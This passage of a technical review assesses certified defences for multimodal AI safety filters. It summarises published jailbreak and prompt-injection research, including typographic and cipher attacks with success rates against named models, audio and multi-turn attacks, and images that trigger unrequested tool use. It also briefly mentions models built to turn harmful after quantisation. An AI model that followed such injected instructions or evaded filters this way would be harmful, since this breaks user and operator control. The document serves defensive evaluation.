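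The software then looks for the worst filter that could have produced this share. It finds the cutoff on γ that has a share p of the original's noisy copies below it. The share of attacked copies below the same cutoff is the guaranteed vote after the attack. With text alone, many noisy copies have the same ratio, so the worst filter may have to flag only some of a tied group. Gaussian noise breaks the ties and leaves exactly one cutoff, which the software can find by repeatedly halving an interval.

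Delattre and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed share never rises as the attacker moves the image further, so the software has to check only the edge of the image radius. It repeats the calculation for one added token, two tokens and so on, which gives each text budget its own image radius.

If the noise masks tokens instead of replacing them, the result is short enough to write out. For d changed tokens and an image change of L2 size ε, the guaranteed share is

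p_adv = βᵈ × Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + βᵈ)/βᵈ) − ε/σ)

This becomes the formula for images when no tokens are changed, and the knapsack bound for masked text when the image is unchanged. As with text alone, random replacement gives nearly the same values when the vocabulary is large.

The table shows the certified image radius for a filter that flags 99% of the noisy copies, with β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, at three decision thresholds:

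| Tokens changed | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.000046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.58 | 3.12 |
| 1 | none | 0.45 | 2.66 |
| 2 | none | none | 2.09 |
| 3 | none | none | 1.20 |
| 4 | none | none | none |

The middle column shows how separate certificates mislead. At τ = 0.2, this filter has a valid image certificate up to 1.58 and a valid text certificate for one token, but an attacker who changes one token may need to move the image by just over 0.45 to get the pair past the filter.

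A cruder but still valid method would take the share of votes guaranteed after the text change and use it as the starting share in the image formula. For a change of one token and an image change of 0.5, that method guarantees 4.4% of the votes, while the joint calculation guarantees 19.3%. The joint figure is higher because the calculation rules out filters that would be worst for the text change and then worst again for the image change.

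The method also applies to data other than images and text. Delattre and colleagues first tried it on census records, which mix numbers with categories such as occupation. With no categories changed, they could certify more than 30% of the records against changes to the numbers within a radius of 1.9, but with two categories changed, they could certify none beyond a radius of 0.75.

### The certified filter and the permitted attack

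The main experiments certify LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that labels an image-text pair safe or unsafe according to a written policy. The certificate covers that label, but not the answer of any assistant that later receives the pair.

The policy text stays fixed, and the attacker can't alter it. Under the policy, LLaVA-Guard must assess the text alone, the image alone and their combined meaning, and answer "safe" when the intent is ambiguous. Rewriting the policy changes the base model, so the operator then needs new certificates.

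In the main tests, the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end of the text and change the image within a set L2 radius. The software pads every text to a fixed length, so added tokens replace padding. Only the padding region receives noise, so the original caption stays readable in every copy.

Delattre and colleagues write that the same framework handles tokens inserted or replaced anywhere. This is straightforward for replacements, but an insertion near the start shifts the later tokens, so a certificate that counts changed positions may have to count every later position as changed.

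### Results on hateful memes

To get examples of combined harm, Delattre and colleagues selected memes from the Hateful Memes collection. They discarded captions that the LLaVA-Guard filter flagged without the picture, used an image-editing model to remove the writing from the pictures, and checked that the filter passed the pictures alone. They then kept the 400 caption-picture pairs that it flagged as unsafe. The filter therefore classifies every example correctly before any attack. The results leave out hateful memes that it misses, because these have no correct label to certify.

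They then compared methods on the 100 examples for which text-only or joint certification gave a guarantee of some size:

| Method | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

By this measure, a certificate that covers both inputs is only slightly weaker than one that covers a single input. The joint row doesn't imply protection against an attacker who uses both averages at once, since the image radius shrinks with each further token. The averages also leave out three-quarters of the examples.

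Certified accuracy at a fixed pair of limits is easier to interpret. With three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, it was 38% for σ = 0.5 and 36% for σ = 1. With five or more added tokens, it was close to zero even when the image was unchanged. Delattre and colleagues don't state whether these are percentages of the 400 examples or of the 100. If they refer to the 100, 38% would be 38 examples, fewer than one in ten of the 400.

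Raising β reduces coverage but increases the text budget. In a test with σ = 1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the share of certified examples from 82% to 59% and raised the average budget from 2.3 tokens to 4. With β = 1, the filter saw only random tokens in place of the attacker's. It certified 41% of the examples, with an average budget of eight tokens, the maximum tested. All the percentages in this test are rounded multiples of 1/17, so the sample was neither the 400 nor the 100 examples and may have been very small.

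The certificates became much weaker when the attacker could replace any token instead of only adding tokens at the end. The average budget was 1.02 tokens for text alone and 0.33 for the joint method. Budgets are whole numbers, so at least two-thirds of the examples had no joint guarantee against even one replaced token. Delattre and colleagues explain that one word can decide how the filter classifies a meme, such as when "hate" replaces "love" in the caption about how many people love you. A person probably wouldn't find the new version kinder, so the example may show that the filter is fragile more than that the meme's meaning changed.

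They also ran the method, without retuning it, on MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of image and text pairs for testing safety. Only 7.5% of its 1,680 samples were harmful solely in combination. On those, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37, close to the results on memes. Because so few samples qualified, the evidence for joint certificates comes from a narrow and carefully selected kind of input, although the method can certify any pair that the filter flags.

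Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on an H100 chip, roughly three times as long as certifying the image alone. Running LLaVA-Guard took nearly all of that time, and the certificate calculation took less than a second. A faster version took 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens. Delattre and colleagues don't explain why the slower version's averages in this comparison are about half those in the table above.

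### Accuracy under noise

Noise makes the filter miss some harmful pairs even when nobody attacks it. How many depends mainly on which tokens the noise can replace. These are the accuracies with σ = 0.5, on examples that LLaVA-Guard classified with 100% accuracy before smoothing:

| Share of tokens replaced (β) | Noise on added tokens only | Noise on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 91.9% |
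| 0.1 | 95.7% | 74.8% |
| 0.25 | 94.0% | 33.8% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 2.9% |

With the usual β of 0.25, protecting only the end of the text lowers accuracy by about six percentage points. Protecting the whole text lowers it by two-thirds, because the noise often destroys the words that make the pair harmful. Image noise does less damage because of the denoising model.

Delattre and colleagues don't state which threshold these accuracies use. The lowest accuracies are hard to reconcile with τ = 0.000046, a threshold at which very few flagged copies are enough to call a pair unsafe. The figures also don't include a false-alarm rate for harmless pairs.

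### An attack test with an ambiguous result

Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter, alternately adjusting the added tokens and the image to raise the share of noisy copies labelled safe. They ran the attack for 20 rounds on 20 examples and reported a quantity called "Safe%". With changes as large as the certificates allowed, Safe% was 74.3. Tripling the image change raised it only to 76.6, while four extra tokens raised it to 90.2.

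They define Safe% as the fraction of trials in which the smoothed probability of "safe" exceeds the decision threshold. But they compare it with 99.995%, the share of safe labels an attacker needs at that threshold, which makes sense only if Safe% is the average share of noisy copies labelled safe. The attack was also built to increase that average. If Safe% were instead an attack success rate, as the definition implies, about three-quarters of the attacks within the certified limits would have succeeded, contradicting the theorem.

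On that second and more likely reading, the filter still labelled about a quarter of the attacked copies unsafe, thousands of times the share it needed, so the certificates held comfortably. But a filter that decided by majority would probably have passed many of the same memes. Delattre and colleagues give no Safe% for the examples before the attack, so it is unclear how much of this the attack caused. The test also used only 1,000 noisy copies to estimate each share, too few to detect a pair that had fallen just below the threshold.

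### How much depends on the threshold

The joint certificate depends on the low threshold. With β = 0.25, a majority vote can't be certified against even one added token, just as with text alone. Random replacement could in theory avoid this limit, but only if the filter flagged almost every possible copy, and 10,000 copies are too few to establish that.

The low threshold also enlarges the image radii. Delattre and colleagues don't give the noise level σ for their comparison of average radii, but it can't have been 0.5, because the largest radius certifiable with 10,000 copies would then be 3.61, less than the reported average of 3.99. The other noise level in their meme experiments was 1, and at that level the low threshold adds 3.91 to the image-only radius that a majority vote would give.

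A low threshold is acceptable if the filter rarely flags harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues calibrated the 0.000046 threshold on harmless text prompts, using their own text filters. Delattre and colleagues used the same threshold for a different filter, which also reads noisy images, and don't report recalibrating it. They checked that image noise alone didn't produce "unsafe" labels on their examples, but they give no results for harmless memes with noise applied to both picture and caption.

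## How much of the published range of attacks the certificates cover

The certificates described so far cover only changes within a limited distance of a particular input. Many published attacks on multimodal models don't make small changes to an existing input, so these certificates don't cover them.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* gives a rough idea of the proportions of published attacks. It sorts 65 peer-reviewed works by the attacker's aim, counting one of them twice. Twenty are about making a model misread its input, 21 about jailbreaks, 14 about making a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, and 11 about corrupting a model during training. Of the 65 works, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio.

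The survey is a little too strict in placing jailbreaks and attacks on a model's instructions largely outside current guarantees. Seferis and colleagues certify refusals, and Delattre and colleagues certify a filter that judges text and image together. But both certificates hold only when the attacker's changes are small.

| Kind of attack | Coverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to an image | Partial | Certified radii are about 1 to 4, but common attacks measure 12 to 24 |
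| Text drawn inside an image | Almost none | Even one small letter is usually too large a change |
| Harmful meaning in symbols or substituted objects | None | The image is not close to any certified one |
| Audio | Partial in principle | The certified change is about half the size of the weakest attack tested |
| Conversations over several turns | Partial, text only | The guarantee allows a few changed characters per message |
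| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | Almost none | The planted text can be long, and the user's request is harmless |

Attacks on training need other defences. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base model, so a certificate computed for a corrupted model is still valid. But if an attacker planted hidden behaviour during training, the certificate doesn't prevent them from activating it with an input change larger than the certified radius.

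### Noise added to an image

Researchers designed image certificates for this kind of attack. In one test by Xia and colleagues, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255. For a 224×224-pixel colour image, the largest such change has an L2 size of about 24.3. By comparison, the certified radius can't exceed 1.60 with the settings used by Seferis and colleagues, and it averaged 3.76 with one added token in the joint certificates of Delattre and colleagues.

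This comparison assumes that all the figures use a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The certified radii can't be on the 0-to-255 scale of image files, because noise with σ = 0.5 or 1 would then be almost invisible. But many models rescale colour values before processing them, which puts black and white nearly four units apart. If the researchers added noise after that step, their radii would be only about a quarter as large on the 0-to-1 scale. The same attack also measures more on a larger image, about 36.5 at 336 pixels square (another common size), and the certified radii don't grow to match.

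With a radius of 3.76, an attacker can change every value in the smaller image by about 2.5 grey levels, or 2.4% of the values by the full 16 levels. With a radius of 1.60, those figures fall to about one grey level and 0.4%.

More noise would not close the gap. Even if Delattre and colleagues' filter flagged all 10,000 noisy copies and used their very low decision threshold, certifying a change of 24.3 would require noise with a standard deviation (σ) of about 3.4, more than three times the range from black to white.

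The survey also describes attacks that use a visible patch, which an attacker can reuse on many images. Changing a 16-by-16-pixel patch from black to white produces an L2 change of about 28, although the patch covers only 0.5% of the image. MMCert limits the number of changed elements, so it suits patches better, but it needs an image that keeps its meaning when most of it is missing.

An attack outside the certified radius may still fail, since the certificate gives no guarantee either way. When Delattre and colleagues attacked their smoothed filter, allowing an image change three times the certified radius barely helped the attack. The difference was smaller than the reported margins of error, and they concluded that the attack had not broken the filter. However, three times a radius of 3 or 4 is at most 12, about half of 24.3.

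Xia and colleagues tested changes of 16/255, and LLaVA 1.5 with their smoothed encoder still answered correctly 87% of the time. Smoothing therefore seems to help against changes much larger than those for which anyone can prove it helps, at least when the attacker wants the model to misread a picture.

Attackers can also change the text. The survey cites work in which coordinated changes to text and image were more effective than changes to either alone. The joint certificate was designed for this case, but it covers only about three added tokens on average. The attack on GPT-3.5 that Kumar and colleagues cite added 20 tokens. Their erase-and-check method can cover that many, but only in text.

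### Text drawn inside an image

Vision-language models can read text in images, and an attacker can put a harmful request in an image instead of typing it. Safety training is often strongest for typed text, so a model may refuse a typed request but comply when the same words appear in an image.

Drawing letters on an image changes few pixels, but changes each one a lot. A small black letter made of 20 pixels on a white background changes the image by an L2 distance of about 7.7. A certified radius of 4 covers at most five such pixels, and a radius of 1.60 covers none.

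In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compared older attacks of this kind with new ones on six models. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and three judge models voted on each answer. An attack counted as successful if at least one of five tries produced clear, usable help with the harmful task. When the judges reached no majority, the researchers used the label least favourable to the attacker.

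FigStep, an older attack that presents the request as an image of text, succeeded on 45.9% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% against Qwen3-VL-235B. It succeeded on at most 11.3% against each of the other four models. The success rate of a similar attack from MM-SafetyBench ranged from 5.0% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.7% against Qwen3-VL-32B.

If a safety filter already recognises an image of text as harmful, a certificate for that image guarantees that faint noise won't hide it from the filter. But writing the request in another font, or moving it across the page, changes the image too much for the certificate to apply. Whether the filter catches the new version then depends on its ordinary accuracy. Delattre and colleagues removed the writing from the pictures in their main tests, so those tests provide no evidence on this.

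### Symbols and substituted objects

Some attacks leave neither harmful words nor harmful objects in view. Azulay and colleagues tested a visual cipher, which expresses the request in symbols that the model has to decode. They also tested pictures in which a harmless object or word stands in for a harmful one, while the rest of the scene suggests the original. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded within five tries, along with comparable attacks that used only text:

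| Model | Visual cipher | Text cipher | Substituted object in a picture | Substituted writing in a picture | Substituted word in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 5.7% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% | 15.1% | 45.6% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 10.7% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 86.8% | 35.6% | 51.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 84.9% | 41.1% | 58.1% | 39.0% |
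| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 58.8% |

Azulay and colleagues emphasise the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the visual cipher succeeded on 40.9% of requests and the text version on 10.7%. On a single try, the figures were 15.1% and 4.4%. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to pictures, but the evidence is mixed. On the other five models, the two ciphers' success rates were within about eight percentage points of each other. A fourth attack, which hides the request in riddles, worked better in text on every model for which they report both versions. FigStep also did better against Claude Haiku 4.5 than the new cipher.

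A model's resistance to one attack did not reliably predict its resistance to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly withstood the ciphers but complied with almost half of the requests that used substituted objects or writing in pictures. Azulay and colleagues add that many attacks failed because the model misunderstood the picture, so models with better visual reasoning might be easier to attack this way.

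Certificates don't cover these attacks because they guarantee a decision only for inputs near a reference input. An attacker who composes a new image has no reason to start close to a certified one. Two 224 × 224 colour images that differ by 0.2 per value on average are at least 77 apart in L2 distance, about 20 times the joint certificates' average radius of 3.76.

A picture with a substituted object has an obvious reference, the original harmful picture. But if the object fills a tenth of the image and the replacement changes the colour values there by 0.3 on average, the two pictures are at least 37 apart. The certificates that Yang and colleagues computed for changes of shape or style come closer to covering this kind of change, but they apply to models that choose among captions and don't cover written answers.

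An operator could instead certify each image as it arrives, but a certificate can hold for a wrong label as well as a right one. With the method of Seferis and colleagues, the model would answer noisy copies of the image, and the judge might correctly classify most of the answers as harmful. That warning would be useful, but it would depend on the judge's accuracy, not on the certificate.

These pictures may also weaken the refusals that smoothing is meant to preserve. In preliminary tests on a smaller Qwen model, Azulay and colleagues found that substituted pictures produced much weaker internal refusal signals than openly harmful ones, even though the model still seemed to infer the harmful concept from the scene.

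### Audio

Attackers can hide changes to audio because louder sounds make quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, attacked a model that can listen and speak at the same time. They allowed changes up to the level where a listener would just begin to hear them. With full access to the model, they forced a chosen response in 91.7% of trials, silenced the model in 88.4% and jailbroke it in 76.2%. In a simulated room, where echoes distorted the attack, they forced the chosen response in 46.3% of trials.

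They also built a certificate, using software that adds Gaussian noise to the model's internal representation of the sound and runs the model 1,000 times. A judge model sorts the responses into nine kinds, and the certificate guarantees that the most common kind stays the same if the representation changes by less than the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, 47.0% of decisions had a certified radius of at least 0.5, and the largest radius that 1,000 runs can certify is 0.616.

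The largest certified change, converted to sound, is about 26 decibels below the level of audibility, or a twentieth of the amplitude at that level. The weakest attacks were 20 decibels below that level, about twice the certified amplitude, and the strongest reached it. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge that their certificate covers none of the attacks they demonstrated.

The 26-decibel figure is an estimate. The proof limits changes to the internal representation, so converting the limit to sound requires knowing how strongly the encoder can amplify a change. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured this amplification on 10,000 recordings and used a value that 95% of them stayed below. An attacker might find a recording or a direction of change that the encoder amplifies more.

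A version of the model trained on noisy sound has no certificate, but it resisted attacks much better than one would expect from the certified radius. At the highest attack level, the attacker forced a chosen response in 8.3% of trials, silenced the model in 11.2% and jailbroke it in 9.1%. The researchers measured silence directly from the sound, so the 11.2% figure doesn't depend on a judge model.

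Certified radii for audio are hard to compare. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that adding noise to the sound wave gives a different guarantee from adding it to features extracted from the wave. A radius of 0.5 in a model's internal representation therefore can't be compared directly with a radius of 0.5 in a sound wave.

Other audio jailbreaks don't hide anything in the sound. The survey describes successful attacks in which someone speaks the harmful request, and others in which changing the language or accent raises the success rate. As with rephrased text, these recordings need not be close to one that a filter already catches. *AudioJailbreak* (May 2025) reported no known defence designed specifically for audio jailbreaks, so the work on certification is very recent.

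### Conversations over several turns

An attacker can lead up to a harmful request through a series of messages that each look acceptable. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites near-perfect success for Crescendo, an attack of this kind, against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. It also cites success rates of 96% to 98% for another method, X-Teaming, and more than 70% for human testers.

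One proposed certificate for text conversations gives a lower limit on the probability that the conversation stays safe through every turn. The attacker may choose each message based on the conversation so far, but the message must stay within a small number of character edits of a reference message. The main experiments allowed five edits.

The simplest way to compute such a limit is to multiply the guarantees for the individual turns. If each turn is at least 95% likely to be safe, the guarantee is 60% for ten turns and 36% for twenty. Liu and colleagues improve on this by sorting conversation states into groups. They expect most turns to stay within a group, where the guarantee is stronger.

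In the worked example, the simple method guarantees 90% per turn, which leaves about 12% after 20 turns. If instead 17 turns stay within a group at 98% each and three move between groups at 70% each, the guarantee is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%. This is twice as high, but it would still allow an attacker to succeed in about three out of four conversations.

A further improvement assumes that each turn has at least a fixed probability of preserving a set fraction of the conversation's margin of safety. If that probability is 98% per turn, the guaranteed probability over 20 turns is about 67%. The assumption has to hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker, but in their experiments Liu and colleagues estimated the probability from samples, which can miss the rare states that a determined attacker would look for.

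Liu and colleagues state that Crescendo is outside the formal guarantee because it works through meaning rather than small edits. A real attacker also writes each message in response to the model's last answer, so it is unclear which reference message the edits should be measured from. They still tested Crescendo-style attacks on six models and measured safety rates 19 to 30 percentage points above the certified limits. They present this as confirmation that the limits hold in practice. The result is an encouraging sign about the models, but it doesn't test whether the certificate is valid, because the attacks are outside the threat model.

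### Instructions hidden in retrieved content

If a model searches the web or reads a user's files, an attacker can plant instructions in material that the user may never have seen. The survey describes altered images that made models use tools their users hadn't asked for, such as one that manages a calendar. In another study, a single image jailbroke a large population of AI agents at once.

An image certificate could cover some of these attacks if the attacker made only a small change to an existing picture. It would have to certify the model's choice of tool, much as Seferis and colleagues treat robot commands as labels.

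A certified safety filter doesn't address this problem. Its certificate protects the "unsafe" label on an input that the filter already classifies as harmful. Here the user's request is harmless, and the action the attacker wants may be too. Creating a calendar entry, for example, breaks no content rule, but it is a security failure if the user didn't ask for it.

Distance is also a problem when the attacker writes a whole document. A planted passage can be hundreds of tokens long, and a new web page has no earlier version to measure a change from.

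The survey describes other defences, including keeping instructions separate from retrieved data, detecting planted instructions and restricting an agent's use of tools. According to the survey, attackers can evade detectors by rephrasing an instruction or spreading it over several steps. Restrictions on tools look more promising for guarantees, because a rule that blocks an action can work even when the attack goes undetected.

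### Evidence on deployment

The experiments described here don't show that any major developer uses certified defences in its products, and in 2022 Jin and colleagues knew of no deployment anywhere. Seferis, Delattre and their colleagues tested openly available models, and Shamsaie and Modarressi used one they had trained further. Liu and colleagues included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reached them through the developers' public interfaces.

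Shamsaie and Modarressi distinguish the model they certify from the one they intend for use. The certified version needs 1,000 runs for each decision. The version for deployment runs once, without extra computation, but has no certificate, so its low attack success rates are measurements with no guarantee behind them.

Azulay and colleagues recommend that developers check a model's answers with a separate classifier. In their preliminary test, a small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters flagged most of the harmful answers that the visual cipher produced and rarely flagged refusals. Such a classifier can work whether the request arrived as text, symbols or sound, because it checks only the answer. It offers no guarantee, but it can catch attacks that none of the certificates cover.

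## What a certificate for a multimodal model should state

Cryptographers have argued for more than twenty years about how to describe a guarantee that holds only within a model. They disagreed about what other people infer from the word "proof", and few disputed the mathematics. The main difficulty with the word "certified" is also what people infer from it.

### The dispute over "provable security"

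Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often leads to confusing papers. They wanted cryptographers to stop using the term "provable security". In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they explain that the word "proof" suggests complete certainty and intimidates non-specialists, who don't expect to read a proof, let alone question it. They prefer "argument" because it encourages people to read the reasoning and question it.

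One example is Bluetooth, which connects nearby devices such as phones and headphones. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and use them to compute a shared key. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure. In his version the six-digit number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices it depended only on the first.

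Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could tamper with the second coordinate without changing the number. In a quarter of pairings, both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew. The attack worked on every implementation of Bluetooth, although the protocol analyzed in the proof would almost always have detected it.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the 2004 criticism "utterly wrong". He argued that a designer's intuition is an especially poor guide in cryptography, because attackers deliberately push a system into states its designer never imagined. When a system with a proof fails, he blamed the definition of security. For example, if a cipher is defined as secure when an attacker can't recover its key, a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets the definition.

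Goldreich thought the term "provable security" was inappropriate because it suggests that people may call a system secure without being able to show that it is. In practice, he asked for clear goals, clear assumptions and a rigorous argument that the system meets the goals if the assumptions hold.

Damgård also found the term misleading and stressed that a proof holds only in a particular model. He defended designing systems so that a proof is possible, which critics said made them needlessly complicated. He replied that an ingredient designers add only to make the proof work may stop an attack nobody has thought of. But Koblitz and Menezes describe a designer who removed a check from a protocol because his proof didn't seem to need it. The check had been there to stop a known attack, which then broke some versions of the new protocol.

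Damgård accepted that practitioners could sometimes go beyond what theorists had proved. Suppose an attacker records a network's encrypted traffic and then breaks into some of its computers, choosing each one based on what the previous ones revealed. Nobody had proved that ordinary encryption limits the attacker to the messages sent to those computers, though this seems obvious. The known proof required a much less efficient kind of encryption. Damgård considered it legitimate to use ordinary encryption here, provided that people understood the extra risk.

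According to Damgård, cryptographers came to expect a security reduction with any new construction. In 2019 Koblitz and Menezes acknowledged that the term "provable security" was firmly established. They also accepted that proofs force designers to be precise and, by ruling out some attacks, let testers concentrate on others. But they still wanted the protocol description, definitions, assumptions and proof to be followed by an explanation that tells practitioners exactly what the theorem guarantees.

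### Existing ways of stating scope

Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), the developer and the evaluator of a product use a document called a security target to agree on the exact security properties and scope of the evaluation. The document describes the configurations for which the evaluation is valid, the assumptions about the product's surroundings, and the threats the product can counter, and explains why it can counter them. The ISO/IEC edition (2023) separates threats, assumptions and the organisation's security policies. This separation helps buyers tell which threats the product should defend against and which assumptions they need to check themselves.

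In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They complain that results on defences routinely can't be compared because researchers start from different assumptions. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it, since many defences look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. They also want researchers to report robustness together with accuracy and other qualities, because improving one often worsens another.

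Guidance on language models is more recent. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, advises developers of the most capable models to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. Developers should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments as new jailbreaks appear, and decide whether all this is enough. The institute wants outsiders to collect or review some of the evidence, and it sees value in publishing a redacted version of the final justification. A companion piece, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The principles list attacks by testers, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks as kinds of evidence. They don't list certificates, though the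 institute doesn't exclude other evidence.

*Position* comes closest to setting rules for certificates. It asks researchers to present them as limited assurances, tied to a particular threat model, perturbation size and kind of data. Researchers should also report computing time, memory use and how easily they can divide the work among processors. They should explain what a radius means for their data, because a radius of 2 might include all the other images in one dataset and none in another.

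### Eleven items and the reasons for them

These documents supply most of the headings that a multimodal certificate needs. The earlier failures of certificates supply the rest.

1. The component certified. A certificate for a safety filter doesn't cover the assistant that answers after the filter has let a request through. The statement should identify the base model and its version, any denoising model and the noise settings. In the Bluetooth case, a small difference between the proven protocol and the real one was enough for an attack.
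2. The decision and its threshold. Readers need to know which label the certificate protects and what share of the votes it requires. The same votes give a much larger radius at a very low threshold than under majority rule.
3. The reference inputs. The statement should explain where they came from, how the researchers selected them and who decided the correct labels. *Position* warns that results on the usual test collections may not carry over to other data.
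4. The permitted change to each input type, separately and jointly. Two certificates that are each valid alone can both fail when an attacker changes text and image together. Readers therefore need joint limits, such as the image radius for no added tokens, for one and for two. Vassilev and colleagues likewise doubt that defences designed for changes to a single input type will hold up. An image radius also means little without the image size and the colour scale.
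5. The input types held fixed. Safety policies, earlier messages, retrieved documents and audio can all influence a model. If the proof assumes that the attacker can't change one of these, the operator has to protect it by other means.
6. The judge model and its error. A judge that misses many harmful answers can make an unsafe model look safe, so its error rates on harmful and harmless answers should appear separately. When the certified component is itself a filter, readers need the filter's own error rates.
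7. Sampling error. This requires the number of noisy copies, the error rate for each certificate and the number of certificates. At a rate of 1%, someone who certifies 400 inputs should allow for about four false certificates. The source of random numbers and the treatment of rounding belong here too.
8. The share of inputs certified, with the excluded ones counted. Vassilev and colleagues note that randomized smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs. An average over the successes conceals the failures, so the count should start from every input that the researchers considered.
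9. False alarms. A filter that labels everything harmful would earn an unlimited radius on every harmful input. The false-alarm rate, measured on harmless inputs with the same noise and threshold, is what separates a useful filter from that one.
10. Differences between the certified and the deployed system. An operator may use fewer noisy copies than the researchers did, or may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues report that this second practice, called quantisation, can make models easier to attack. An attacker can even prepare a language model that appears harmless until someone quantises it.
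11. Attacks tested outside the limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers hadn't calculated tiny changes to pixels. They had cropped, masked or blurred images, and a distance limit may well exclude changes of that kind.

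### The joint certificate, item by item

Delattre and colleagues presented a certificate for text and image together at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It shows what a completed list would look like, and the table compares it with the one-line claim "certified against multimodal jailbreaks". Delattre and colleagues don't make that claim, and they warn that people may mistake certificates for complete safety guarantees.

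| Item | What a buyer might take from the one-line claim | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The whole AI system | LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, with an image denoiser. Model size and choice of denoiser: not reported |
| Decision and threshold | The system never gives a harmful answer | The filter answers "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of votes are "unsafe" |
| Reference inputs | Any harmful request | 400 memes that the filter flags only when text and image are combined. Number of memes searched to find them: not reported |
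| Permitted change | Any jailbreak | Tokens added at the end of the text, together with a limited L2 change to the image. Image size and colour scale: not reported |
| Held fixed | Nothing | The safety policy and, in the main tests, the original caption |
| Judge and its error | No errors | No separate judge. The filter's own error rate: not reported |
| Sampling error | None | 1% per certificate, with 10,000 noisy copies. Random number generator: not reported |
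| Share certified | Everything | 38% with three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, at σ = 0.5. Whether this is a share of 400 examples or of 100: not reported |
| False alarms | Few | Not reported |
| Certified and deployed system | The same | No deployment described |
| Attacks outside the limit | All fail | Up to three times the image radius, or four extra tokens, on 20 examples. Rephrased captions and text drawn in images: not reported |

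Delattre and colleagues have published their code, which may fill some of the gaps. Others would need new experiments.

The entry for permitted change is hard to complete because the paper gives no single figure covering both text and image changes for its main examples. The nearest equivalent comes from a small test at σ = 1, where the largest text budget for certified examples averaged 3.07 tokens and the image radius at that budget averaged 3.21. The largest useful text budget is also unclear. The main text describes certificates at σ = 1 as vacuous beyond three tokens, while an appendix gives seven tokens as the largest budget with any certified examples.

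That appendix also reverses the decision rule. It defines the image radius as the largest change for which the share of unsafe votes stays below a limit, whereas in the theorem the share stays above a limit. This looks like a writing error, and the main text is clear, but a reader who started from the appendix would misunderstand what the certificate protects. A certificate should therefore state its decision rule explicitly.

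Counting the excluded inputs could lower the reported average considerably. The main comparison's average of 3.07 added tokens covers only the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a guarantee against changed text. If the researchers tested 400 examples and the other 300 had no such guarantee, the average over all 400 would be about 0.8.

The filter's error rate matters more than usual because the researchers also used the filter to select the test examples, and they don't report how often people would agree with its selections. The certified accuracy therefore measures how consistent the filter is with its own earlier classifications.

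The missing false-alarm rate is the most serious gap. With 10,000 noisy copies, one unsafe vote is a share of 0.0001, more than twice the threshold of 0.000046, so a single vote makes the smoothed filter answer "unsafe". If the base filter wrongly flags one in every 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless meme, the smoothed filter will raise a false alarm on that meme about 63% of the time.

The same threshold can let harmful memes through. The theorem concerns the true share of unsafe votes, meaning the share among infinitely many noisy copies. If an attack within the certified limits pushed this share down to just above 0.000046, a fresh set of 10,000 copies would contain an unsafe vote only about 37% of the time. With 100,000 copies, the filter would still catch such a meme only about half the time, because it would need at least five unsafe votes to exceed the threshold.

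This is the worst case the certificate allows. In Delattre and colleagues' attack test, the memes probably kept far more "unsafe" votes. But an operator who copied their settings would have a filter with a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

### Whether anyone would read it

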